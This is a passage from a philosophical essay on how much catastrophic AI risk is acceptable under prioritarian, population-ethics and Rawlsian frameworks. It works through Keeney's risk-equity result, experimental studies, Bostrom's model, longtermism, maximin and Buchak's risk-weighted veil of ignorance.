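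The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people with the certain loss of 200. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would deal with the possible disaster first because he thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. Some of that harm would presumably fall on survivors living in a ruined country, and a prioritarian would give their losses extra weight. This reasoning makes near-extinction worse than the number of deaths alone would make it, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves no survivors.

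A drawback of adding the flattening function is that a safety agency could not value a reduction in one person's risk without knowing what would happen to everyone else. Adler and colleagues give an example in which a policy saves a man called Joe from a 25% risk of death. With the logarithm as the flattening function, saving him is worth about 58% more if two other people would die in the same event than if they would survive it, even though his own risk and benefit are the same in both cases.

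The choice of rule also affects spending. In a simple model by Rheinberger and Treich, identical people pay to limit the damage from a disaster. A planner who is averse to catastrophe spends more than a utilitarian would, and one who prefers shared fates spends less.

### Keeney's conflict between equal risks and large disasters

Many people want to spread risks of death evenly, a preference known as risk equity. In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that this preference conflicts with catastrophe aversion when people's risks are independent.

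Suppose one person faces a 20% risk of death and another faces none. The expected number of deaths is 0.2, and they cannot both die. If we even out the risks, each faces 10%. The expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but there is now a 1% chance that both die.

In general, if two people face independent risks of p + e and p − e, the expected number of deaths is always 2p, and the chance that both die is

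(p + e) × (p − e) = p² − e².

As the two risks get closer to equal, e shrinks and the chance that both people die rises. The chance that neither dies rises by the same amount, and the chance of exactly one death falls. Anyone who always prefers more equal risks must therefore prefer a wider spread in the number of deaths. Adler and colleagues point out that this affects ex ante prioritarians, who are indifferent to catastrophes as such but favour equal risks between people who are otherwise equally well off. When risks are independent, these prioritarians end up favouring the more catastrophic policy.

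The conflict depends on the risks being independent. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, both preferences are satisfied, because each person faces a 50% risk and there is no chance that both die. According to Rheinberger and Treich, later work extended Keeney's result to some correlated risks, provided that evening out the risks does not make them less correlated.

The result therefore applies to some AI disasters more than others. If AI-assisted attacks strike different cities independently, moving protection from the safest city to the most exposed one evens out the risks but makes it more likely that several cities suffer at once. But an AI system that would kill everyone already exposes each person to the same risk, so someone can want equal risks and still be averse to extinction to any degree.

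### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed experiments in which people chose between risks to other people's lives, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. The choices were hypothetical, and few participants can have had practice deciding who should face a risk of death.

In one experiment, Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to imagine 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease, with too little serum to protect them all fully. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10% risk of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners instead would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. The expected number of deaths was 10 either way. All but one participant chose equal doses.

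The experiment is good evidence that people want to share risks fairly, but it provides little evidence about their attitude to disasters. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched the choices almost perfectly. Equal doses make the number of deaths slightly more variable, so the result counts as evidence against catastrophe aversion, but participants are unlikely to have noticed the difference. The standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones.

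Jones-Lee and Loomes tested that attitude more directly in a study of the London Underground. They asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were. When the participants had to assign a safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents. Slovic and colleagues gave several hundred students a choice between reducing accidents that kill one person and reducing accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person.

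A few studies point the other way. Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether it was better to sacrifice one person to save 99 others, or to let each of the 100 face an independent 1% risk. The sacrifice was preferred by 100 participants, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the study, 42 out of 53 preferred the shared risk. Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French officials, who were responsible for local safety and may have had their jobs in mind. Itaoka and colleagues also found catastrophe aversion in choices about nuclear power, where participants paid more attention to the size of a possible accident than to its probability. Rheinberger's study of road accidents found the opposite. The nuclear study may be the better guide to AI, because people dread both nuclear accidents and AI catastrophes and have little control over either.

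The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain option. When the same results were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A later version by Druckman mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain option.

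The experiments are not much of a guide to what people would think of extinction on reflection. Most involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and even 200 million deaths, the largest number in any of the studies, would be only about 2.5% of the people now alive. People also find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues found that participants were largely insensitive to how many lives a programme saved when the number at risk was much larger. A person who cannot picture the difference between 10,000 deaths and 20,000 may choose as if the second disaster were hardly worse, even if they don't believe that.

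### Killing 97% of people or risking everyone

In Nick Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only people alive now, launching a superintelligent AI increases life expectancy even at a 97% risk that everyone dies, provided that survivors can expect to live for 1,400 years. Bostrom noted that the 97% could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In a 2026 online exchange with him, a commenter therefore proposed a different deal, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The model gives both deals the same value, although everyone shares the same fate only in the first.

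The commenter argued that almost everyone would find the certain killing horrible. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the gamble even worse, because the 3% who survive the killing could have descendants, while the gamble will probably leave nobody alive. Anyone who rejects the killing should therefore reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that it doesn't account for how benefits are distributed. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would also give everyone the same chance but lead to extremely unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians.

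It also matters to some prioritarians. Suppose everyone alive has 40 years left, and treat those years as their well-being. The table uses the square root as the weighting function, and each figure is the number of years that would be equally good if everyone were certain to get it.

| Rule | Hold back | 97% chance that everyone dies | Kill a random 97% | Kill a known 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
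| Ex ante prioritarianism | 40 | 42 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Ex post prioritarianism | 40 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 40 | 42 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

An ex post prioritarian can accept the commenter's conclusion without considering future generations, because she rejects the gamble as firmly as the killing. Someone who uses the equally distributed equivalent rejects the killing because it is so unequal, but the gamble is not. The commenter can persuade her only by appealing to the loss of future generations.

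But the square root does not rule out mass killing in general. If the deal killed 80% of people and gave the other 20% 1,400 years each, all three prioritarian rules would rank it above holding back, even if we knew who the victims were. Most people would still find the deal horrible, so a moderate degree of priority does not explain what is wrong with it.

### People who would never exist

Someone who never exists has no level of well-being, so people who are never born because of extinction are not among the worst off. Priority to the worst off alone therefore provides no reason to give their absence extra weight. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, their absence is not a loss.

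Anyone who thinks it is a loss needs a way to compare populations of different sizes. Adler and Treich describe the main utilitarian options. Total utilitarianism counts every added life worth living as an improvement. It implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Average utilitarianism avoids that conclusion, but it implies that adding a life not worth living can be an improvement if existing lives are even worse. Critical-level utilitarianism counts an added life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some fixed level.

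Adding up priority-weighted well-being makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach than adding up well-being itself. If 100 people are at level 100, it takes more than 10,000 people at level 1 to outweigh them in a utilitarian sum. If we add up the square roots of well-being instead, each person at level 100 contributes 10 and each person at level 1 contributes 1, so it takes only a little over 1,000. The weights that favor helping a badly off person who already exists also make it look valuable to create more people who are badly off.

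A prioritarian can also use a critical level, subtracting its weighted value for each person. The choice greatly affects the acceptable risk of extinction. In the earlier case, two equal-sized groups are at levels 80 and 4, success raises the worse-off group by 20, and a catastrophe takes everyone to 0. Suppose also that, without a catastrophe, one future person will exist at level 100 for each person alive today.

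| Critical level | Utilitarian limit | Prioritarian limit, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| 36 | 8.6% | 13.3% |
| 100 (future people add nothing) | 19.2% | 20.9% |

Priority raises the limit in every row because the benefits go to people who are badly off. If they went to the better-off group instead, the prioritarian limits would be 3.3%, 5.3% and 8.8%. The larger the future population, the more it determines the limit under both views. With 1,000 future people for each person alive and a critical level of 0, the limit when the worse-off group gains is about 0.010% for the utilitarian and 0.014% for the prioritarian.

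Fleurbaey and Zuber extend the equally distributed equivalent to populations of different sizes. They count everyone who ever lives, including past generations, and value an outcome as

α(n) × (E − c),

where n is the number of people, E is their equally distributed equivalent, c is a fixed level at or above that of a life just worth living, and α(n) is a factor that rises with n. If everyone is above c, a larger population is better. They also require α(n) to rise less than in proportion to n, so each extra person adds less than the one before.

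They let the critical level for new people rise with the well-being of the existing population, because they proved that a fixed level does not fit the rest of their approach. If the level must not depend on how well off existing people are, only two kinds of rule remain. On one, adding a person is always good, even if her life is almost as bad as a life can be. On the other, adding a person is bad unless her life is as good as a life can be, in which case it makes no difference.

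α(n) then mostly determines how bad extinction is. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, 900 billion more will live if humanity survives, and all of them are at the same level above c. The last row is the limiting case, in which value rises in proportion to the number of people, as it does for total utilitarians.

| How value rises with the number of people | Value if humanity continues, compared with extinction now | Avoids the Repugnant Conclusion? |
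|---|---|---|
| Not at all | The same | Yes |
| Towards a ceiling, as n / (n + 10 billion) | 1.09 times | Yes |
| With the square root of n | 3.2 times | No |
| In proportion to n | 10 times | No |

The rules that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion also make the loss of future generations look small in this example, because so many people have already lived. A prioritarian who finds both the Repugnant Conclusion and this result hard to accept must choose between them. The weighting function doesn't help with this choice, because everyone in the example is equally well off.

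When some people are worse off than others, very strong priority to the worst off can count in favour of extinction. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that as priority grows stronger, the equally distributed equivalent approaches the level of the worst-off person. If population size makes no difference and the future would contain one life worse than any so far, ending humanity now would prevent that life and leave the worst-off person in history at a higher level. This is a strong reason not to combine nearly absolute priority with a rule that gives no value to additional good lives.

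### If future people are richer than us

Economic growth may make future people much better off than people today. If so, a prioritarian gives less weight to losses that leave them alive but somewhat poorer. Adler and Treich show that if future generations will be better off, a prioritarian puts a lower cost on carbon emissions than a utilitarian does.

They also consider how much one generation should save for the next. Suppose that each unit people save today gives the next generation two units to consume, and that well-being rises with the square root of consumption. A utilitarian planner would save until the next generation consumed four times as much as the present one. A prioritarian planner who summed the square roots of each generation's well-being would stop at about 2.5 times, and the more priority she gave to the worse off, the closer she would bring the two generations to equal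 consumption.

Delaying AI development can be like saving if people who are poor or ill today wait longer for AI's benefits so that later generations have a better future. Giving priority to the worst off weakens the case for delay if the main effect is to make a rich future slightly richer. This argument does not apply if the delay prevents a permanent dystopia, because the people living in it would also be badly off.

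Some future people may also be poor even if the average is high. Adler and Treich simplify the savings problem by assuming that well-being is proportional to consumption, and they allow the next generation to divide its wealth unequally. A planner who uses the square root aims for only half as much future consumption, relative to the present, if one of two future people would get everything as she would if they shared equally. If her degree of priority γ is above 1, inequality has the opposite effect, and she saves more to protect the poorer person. If AI's owners take most of the future gains, two prioritarians could therefore disagree about whether that inequality is a reason for people today to give up more or less.

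### Does the case for the long term survive?

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future, mainly because so many people may live then. They estimate 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and 10²⁷ if it settles the solar system.

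They claim that the argument survives a switch to ex post prioritarianism, but they support it only briefly. They argue that risk aversion strengthens their case, because the measures they recommend reduce the risk of catastrophe, and then say that similar remarks apply to ex post priority. Ex post priority does resemble risk aversion when everyone shares the same fate, but the analogy is incomplete because ex post priority also gives extra weight to people who are badly off now, and those people compete with future people for the same resources.

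One of Greaves and MacAskill's comparisons shows how much this could matter. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. Suppose that there will be 10¹⁴ future people, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion of safety work removes 0.001% of that risk. Safety work then saves only 0.001 lives per $100, so the nets are better even without giving priority to the worst off. Greaves and MacAskill consider these estimates unreasonably pessimistic. If the risk is 1% instead, safety work saves one life per $100, 40 times as many as the nets. A prioritarian would still choose the nets if she gave saving a child from malaria more than 40 times the weight of an additional future life. With the same 1% risk but 10²⁷ future people, she would have to give it more than 400 trillion times the weight.

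So the claim is plausible for moderate degrees of priority if the expected number of future people is enormous and their existence counts as a benefit. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the second condition is controversial, since on person-affecting views extinction is bad only because it harms people who are alive. They reply that AI could also make life much worse for a huge future population that would exist either way. Preventing that outcome is valuable on most views about population.

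Giving priority to the worst off does not always make preventing a bad future more urgent than it is for a utilitarian. Suppose that a bad future would leave people with a well-being of 4 instead of 100. For a utilitarian, sparing one future person that loss matters 4.8 times as much as giving 20 units to someone alive today. If we give priority to the worst off by taking the square root of each person's well-being, it matters 7.6 times as much when the person alive today is at 80, but only 2.8 times as much when she is at 4. Large numbers of future people can make up for the lower ratio.

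## What would Rawls's principles permit?

Rawls's theory does not set a single limit on catastrophic AI risk. Maximin, its best-known cautious rule, forbids gambling on catastrophe only under special conditions, and one of these is not met for people whose lives are already intolerable. His difference principle concerns how people share the gains from AI, so it could rule out even a perfectly safe AI system.

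### Three rules that are easy to confuse

The maximin rule for choices under uncertainty selects the option whose worst possible result is best. Leximin instead compares how individuals fare, and the difference principle compares the lifetime prospects that economic systems offer the least advantaged social class.

Suppose an AI project would raise the typical prospects of unskilled workers from 20 to 30, with a small chance of a catastrophe that takes everyone to 0. Nobody is below 10 today, but even if the project succeeds, one unlucky person will end up at 5. Maximin favours not pursuing the project, because 0 is worse than 10. Leximin ranks even the successful outcome below the present situation, because 5 is below 10. The difference principle favours the project, provided that no other arrangement would do more for the workers and that the project respects their basic liberties.

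Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, treated the difference principle as a consequence of maximin. Someone who follows maximin without knowing her place in society has to judge every society as if she were certain to be its worst-off member. But Rawls later denied that maximin alone could justify the difference principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Some rival principles also guarantee basic liberties and a decent minimum income, so their worst results are tolerable and maximin's extreme caution is unnecessary. His main argument against these rivals was reciprocity, the idea that better-off people should not gain at the expense of worse-off people. Someone can therefore accept the difference principle for taxes and wages but reject maximin for AI risk,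 or the other way round.

### The original position

Rawls used maximin in an argument about the basic principles of a just society. He imagined people choosing those principles behind a veil of ignorance, where they know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents, religion or aims. Nobody in this "original position", as he called it, can tailor the principles to her own advantage, so he thought whatever the parties agreed on would be fair.

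He argued that they would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, political rights and the freedom and integrity of the person. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities satisfy the difference principle. The basic liberties come first, so a society may not trade them for wealth.

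According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought it rational to follow maximin when three conditions hold:

- The chooser has no secure basis for estimating probabilities.
- The maximin option guarantees an acceptable minimum, and she cares little about gains above it.
- Every other option has a possible result that she could not accept.

Rawls later said that the condition about probabilities matters least. He thought the original position met all three conditions, since the parties choose once, can never renegotiate, and might lose their freedom of religion if they chose utilitarianism.

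Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday choices, and he gave a counterexample. One lottery pays either 0 or n, and a second pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 100, maximin favours the second lottery, which pays 0.01 or 1, over the first, which pays 0 or 100. That choice is absurd if the prizes are in dollars. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the second lottery makes sense for someone who needs 0.01 to stay alive.

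### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are insecure. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that scientists have no consensus on the chance of human extinction from AI beyond general agreement that it is not zero. Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone has grounds for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

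Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance is rare, and that people can often place a probability within a range. A range is sometimes enough to decide whether to go ahead. Suppose the risk is between 1% and 5%. Going ahead has the higher expected value if the break-even risk is 10%, and holding back has the higher expected value if it is 0.5%. The chooser needs another rule, such as maximin, only if the break-even risk falls inside the range.

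Harsanyi denied that anyone could avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if he loses. If you bet on a win, you are acting as if his chances were at least even, whether or not you thought about probabilities. Someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst result were certain or nearly so, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two dogs' choices, for example about cars and strangers, but it doesn't follow that the dogs, or people in a similar position, have good evidence for those probabilities.

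The condition about small gains is harder to meet. It is nearly true of some rich people. In the version of Jones's model with a ceiling on well-being, even infinite wealth would do an average American little good. But the condition is false of someone dying of a disease that AI might cure, or living in extreme poverty that AI might end. Holding back on AI would guarantee her only her current situation, which she cannot accept.

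A person behind the veil could turn out to be anyone, so holding back guarantees her only the life of the worst-off person alive, even if most people live comfortably. In the earlier example, with one group at 80 and another at 4, maximin requires her to refuse a project that would probably add 20 to the group at 4, because a catastrophe would take everyone to 0. She would give up a large gain to protect a minimum of 4, and Rawls's argument does not apply if that minimum is unacceptable.

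A Rawlsian can reply that a rich society could raise poor people's incomes through taxes and transfers, so it should not present a dangerous technology as their only hope. This reply is weaker for patients with diseases that nobody can yet cure, and for poor countries that cannot count on help from rich ones. People in these situations may still have good reasons to refuse a particular risk, since even a very hard life can contain much worth keeping. But they would have to compare the size of the risk with what they might gain, which maximin does not allow.

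A catastrophe plainly meets the condition about unacceptable results. But maximin favours holding back only if holding back could not lead to a result that is just as bad.

### A limited precautionary principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend a limited version of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against serious threats without waiting for proof. He imagined a choice between two options with unknown probabilities. The first leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and the second to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. An extra $50 isn't worth an unknown chance of being shot. Gardiner concluded that society should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about much else in the principle seem to agree that the threat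 must be realistic.

Gardiner thinks that climate change and genetically modified crops both meet the conditions. He argues, for example, that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, because a large rise in energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment. He adds that strict rules against modified crops might remove a cheap source of food for people in extreme deprivation. Consumers in rich countries could easily give up the benefits of these crops, but people who are short of food could not.

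Sunstein also worries that the principle is trivial where it does apply. If society can remove a danger of catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, it hardly needs a special rule to do so. But people can break even a trivial principle. Suppose an AI company releases a model two weeks early with its safety tests unfinished. Hardly anyone gains much from those two weeks, and the company may have added to the risk of a catastrophe. Gardiner's principle rules out the release without requiring an estimate of how probable a catastrophe is. It provides much less support for giving up advanced AI for decades, which Sunstein thinks would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

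*There is no core to precaution* objects that no single decision rule captures precaution. The paper describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that together they fit our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. For instance, a crew that slows down in fog is taking care without comparing the worst cases of two options. An AI developer could likewise be cautious by increasing a system's abilities in small steps and checking the system after each one.

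### Would maximin forbid ordinary life?

Harsanyi thought that maximin was irrational as a general rule. Suppose you live in New York and can have either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent job in Chicago, which you can reach in time only by plane. The worst result of going is death in a crash, which is worse than being stuck in a poor job, so maximin requires you to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

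Rawls's conditions exclude most of these cases. Airlines have known accident rates, and the better job matters a great deal to the person who wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people in ordinary life can often recoup their losses and choose again, but the parties in the original position cannot. This defence suits extinction better than almost any other risk, since nobody could recover from it. A society that holds back on AI can usually reverse that decision later, but not in time to help patients who die in the meantime.

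Harsanyi also argued that maximin is reasonable only where it leads to much the same choices as expected utility. The break-even formula supports this. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the formula allows a risk of up to 10%, while maximin forbids even a risk of one in a billion. If people care so little about further gains that success is worth only 0.001, the break-even risk falls to about 0.001%, and expected utility is nearly as strict as maximin. So Rawls's conditions make maximin look reasonable largely by picking out cases in which there is little to gain. Maximin still has the advantage of not requiring a probability estimate, which is useful when estimates differ as widely as they do for AI.

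Economists often object that maximin assumes an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection when the probabilities are truly unknown, because someone who doesn't know the probabilities cannot be ignoring how low they are. But he thinks maximin could ruin a society that applied it to every risk. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 very bad hazards with known probabilities, some as high as 90%. Maximin would require it to spend heavily on every possible catastrophe, which may leave nothing for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

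Sunstein would have regulators ask how much worse one worst case is than another, and how much they would lose by avoiding the worse one. Suppose one option has a best case of 10 and a worst case of −5, while another has a best case of 15 and a worst case of −6. The right choice depends on whether the step from −5 to −6 is trivial or a matter of life and death. If the worst cases are about equally bad, Sunstein would favour an option with a much better best case. He thinks strong protective measures, including against AI, are reasonable when a real catastrophe is possible and waiting for more evidence would be imprudent. His questions concern society's total losses, so a Rawlsian would also want to know how much of the loss falls on the badly off.

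### When holding back can also end in disaster

If a competitor may build the same AI system, or a pandemic that AI could have stopped may wipe out humanity, then holding back can also end in extinction. The worst cases of the two options are then equally bad, so maximin favours neither. One way to break the tie, modelled on leximin, is to compare the next-worst outcomes, though this can lead to startling recommendations.

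| Option | Chance that everyone falls to 0 | Level otherwise | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 60% | 90 | 36 |
| Hold back | 1% | 50 | 49.5 |

The worst result is 0 either way. The next-worst result is 90 for going ahead and 50 for holding back, so the tie-breaking rule favours going ahead, even though going ahead makes a catastrophe 60 times as likely. If we dismissed the 1% chance as unrealistic, the worst result of holding back would be 50. Maximin would then forbid going ahead, even if the risk of going ahead were one in a million instead of 60%.

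What maximin permits therefore depends largely on Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. But it is hard to decide which threats are realistic without considering how probable they are, and maximin was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Which option maximin favours also depends on who is choosing. A single developer may think extinction is possible whatever it does, because its competitors will carry on. If all the leading developers decide together and can enforce their agreement, the worst outcome of holding back may be much better. Maximin can therefore favour a joint halt without favouring any one of them halting alone.

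### Who the least advantaged are

Harsanyi argued against the difference principle using cases about individuals. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, contrary to common sense. Rawls answered that his principle was not meant for small-scale decisions by doctors or universities. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change, since a government that allocates medical staff makes the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients.

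A better defence depends on what is being decided, not on the number of people. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, stresses Rawls's claim that the right principle for a thing depends on the nature of that thing. The difference principle applies to what Rawls called the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law and economic system. He left the care of people with serious illnesses and disabilities to other principles.

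Rawls's least advantaged are a narrower group than the phrase suggests. He defined them as the lowest income class, and at first suggested either unskilled workers or people on half the median income. He assumed they take a full part in the economy and have health in the normal range, so a patient too ill to work who hopes AI will find a cure is not in this group. A farmer in a poor country is also excluded when Americans apply the difference principle to their own institutions, because the parties in the original position choose principles for one self-contained society.

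Someone who loses her job to AI and can't find another is a harder case. Rawls said that people unwilling to work must support themselves, but only where there is plenty of work. She would probably still count among the least advantaged, and if AI did most jobs, so would many others.

### What share of the gains must reach them

The difference principle requires the economic system that makes the least advantaged as well off as possible while respecting everyone's basic liberties and opportunities. It does not require any fixed share of AI's gains to go to the least advantaged. The table gives invented lifetime prospects for two classes of equal size.

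| Economic system | Poorer class | Richer class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| AI with light taxes | 22 | 120 | 71 |
| AI with widely shared ownership | 30 | 100 | 65 |
| AI with very heavy taxes | 26 | 70 | 48 |

The principle selects widely shared ownership. Light taxes would leave both classes better off than without AI, but the poorer class would get 22, compared with 30 under shared ownership. Very heavy taxes would narrow the gap between the classes, but both would be worse off than under shared ownership. An AI company therefore cannot satisfy the principle just by showing that its technology makes poor people a little richer.

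Rawls doubted that capitalism with a welfare state could meet this standard. He thought wide private ownership of productive wealth or a market form of socialism was more likely to do so. The choice would matter even more in an economy where most income went to the owners of AI systems and little to workers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls wanted legislators to apply the difference principle and did not want it in the constitution for courts to enforce. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports a dispute over whether private companies belong to the basic structure. If they do not, the difference principle does not apply directly to a company's decision to release a model, but it still applies to the laws that determine who owns the model and how much tax its owners pay.

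### Can economic gains justify a risk of death?

In Rawls's theory, higher incomes for the poor cannot justify taking away anyone's basic liberties. These liberties include the freedom and integrity of the person, which killing someone presumably violates. If exposing people to a risk of death also violates this liberty, the difference principle cannot permit that risk, however much the poor would gain.

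Taken literally, this would forbid building roads, since some of the people who use them will die in crashes. But Rawls later weakened his wording in a way that allows some risk, promising everyone a "fully adequate" scheme of equal liberties rather than the most extensive one. People who face an ordinary risk on the road can still plan their lives and use their rights. Liberties are much less clearly adequate if people face a one-in-ten chance of being killed by a technology over which they have no say. Rawls gave no number, so the line between these cases is a matter of judgement.

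The priority of liberty also limits which benefits can count in AI's favour. A society may restrict a basic liberty only to strengthen the whole system of liberties, so cheaper goods or faster growth cannot justify a restriction. Aaronson's argument that AI might save humanity from other dangers has the right form, because it compares one threat to people's lives with another.

Medical advances are probably also the kind of benefit that Rawls's principles would allow to be weighed against the risk. Rawls later added a principle that takes priority even over the basic liberties and requires society to meet people's basic needs, at least to the extent that people need this to understand and use their rights. A Rawlsian could therefore calculate a break-even risk that includes the lives AI would save and leaves out most of the extra consumption. That limit might not be low, since longer lives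 alone could justify a risk of up to 25% in Jones's model.

Rawls did not give liberty priority in societies whose conditions do not yet allow it. For them he had a more general conception of justice, in which liberty and income are both goods to distribute for the benefit of the least favoured. His principles might therefore allow a very poor country, but not a rich one, to accept some danger for the sake of higher incomes.

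Under another of Rawls's principles, each generation should save as much for the next as it could rationally expect earlier generations to have saved for it. If we extend this idea from savings to risks, people today should ask which risks they would have wanted earlier generations to take. Few would have wanted the scientists of 1942 to risk setting the atmosphere on fire just to live more comfortably.

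Druzin and colleagues also emphasize survival, but they base their argument on international law. They argue that the right to life and the precautionary principle together already oblige states to act against the threat of extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how likely it is.

### Between Harsanyi and Rawls

In Harsanyi's version of the veil, each person has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility, so she would choose the society with the highest average well-being. Rawls agreed that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties used any, but he objected to probabilities that had no basis in evidence.

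Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps the equal chances but makes the parties cautious. In her theory, which Weithman explains in simple terms, the value of a gamble starts with the minimum it guarantees. Each possible step above the minimum adds its size multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a 50% chance of a gain adds only a quarter of its size. If r(x) = 0 whenever x is less than 1, only the minimum counts, and the person follows maximin.

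The earlier gamble takes everyone from 50 to either 100 or 0. If r(x) = x² and the chance of ending at 0 is p, going ahead is worth (1 − p)² × 100, which is more than 50 when p is below 29.3%. Harsanyi's rule gives a limit of 50%, and maximin gives 0%.

If people start at different levels, a person behind the veil doesn't know who she will be or whether the AI system will succeed. We can treat both uncertainties as one gamble. For the groups at 80 and 4, holding back is worth 4 + (½)² × 76 = 23. If success adds 20 to the worse-off group and a catastrophe takes everyone to 0, going ahead is worth

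(1 − p)² × 24 + ((1 − p)/2)² × 56 = 38 × (1 − p)².

This is more than 23 if p is below 22.2%.

| Choice behind the veil | Limit if the better-off group gains | Limit if the worse-off group gains |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi, expected utility | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Buchak, with r(x) = x² | 9.4% | 22.2% |
| Maximin | 0% | 0% |

Buchak's limits are close to those of the ex post prioritarian who uses the square root, 8.8% and 20.9%. They lie on both sides of Harsanyi's, so caution about one's own place in society can raise the acceptable risk if the gains go to the worse off.

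Buchak holds that when we take risks for other people and don't know their attitudes to risk, we should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. The limit therefore depends on how much caution is reasonable. If r(x) = x³ is still reasonable, the limit in the case where everyone starts at 50 falls from 29.3% to 20.6%.

In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel argues that this way of choosing can go against everyone's preferences and can guarantee a worse distribution. As an example of the second problem, suppose a coin toss will leave two people either both at 10 or both at 100. Under an alternative, they would be at 0 and 36 instead of both at 10, or at 84 and 140 instead of both at 100. With r(x) = x², the worse-off person has a weight of ¾ and the better-off person ¼. The alternative is then worse however the coin lands, since it is worth 9 instead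 of 10, or 98 instead of 100. But someone behind the veil sees four equally likely positions and values the alternative at 35.75 and the original at 32.5, so she would choose the alternative even though she knows it will lead to a worse distribution by her own standard.

Weithman objects to the equal chances because, to use them, the parties must know how many people would be in each social class under every principle they consider. He finds it implausible that they could know this. Buchak's limit depends heavily on these numbers. If the group at 4 made up nine tenths of the population instead of half, the limit when that group gains would rise from 22% to 56%. Class sizes would be especially hard to predict in an economy that AI had transformed.

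Better decision theory may not settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that their versions of the veil of ignorance express different moral ideals. Rawls modelled autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi modelled an impersonal concern for the total. A proof that people with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average welfare will not persuade someone who thinks each person is owed terms she can accept.

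### Experiments behind the veil

In 1987, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey tested what people would choose in something like the original position. They had groups of undergraduates at American universities agree on a rule for distributing income before anyone knew which share they would get. The students could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. They favoured the last rule. Maximising the lowest income was the least popular, preferred by fewer than 5%.

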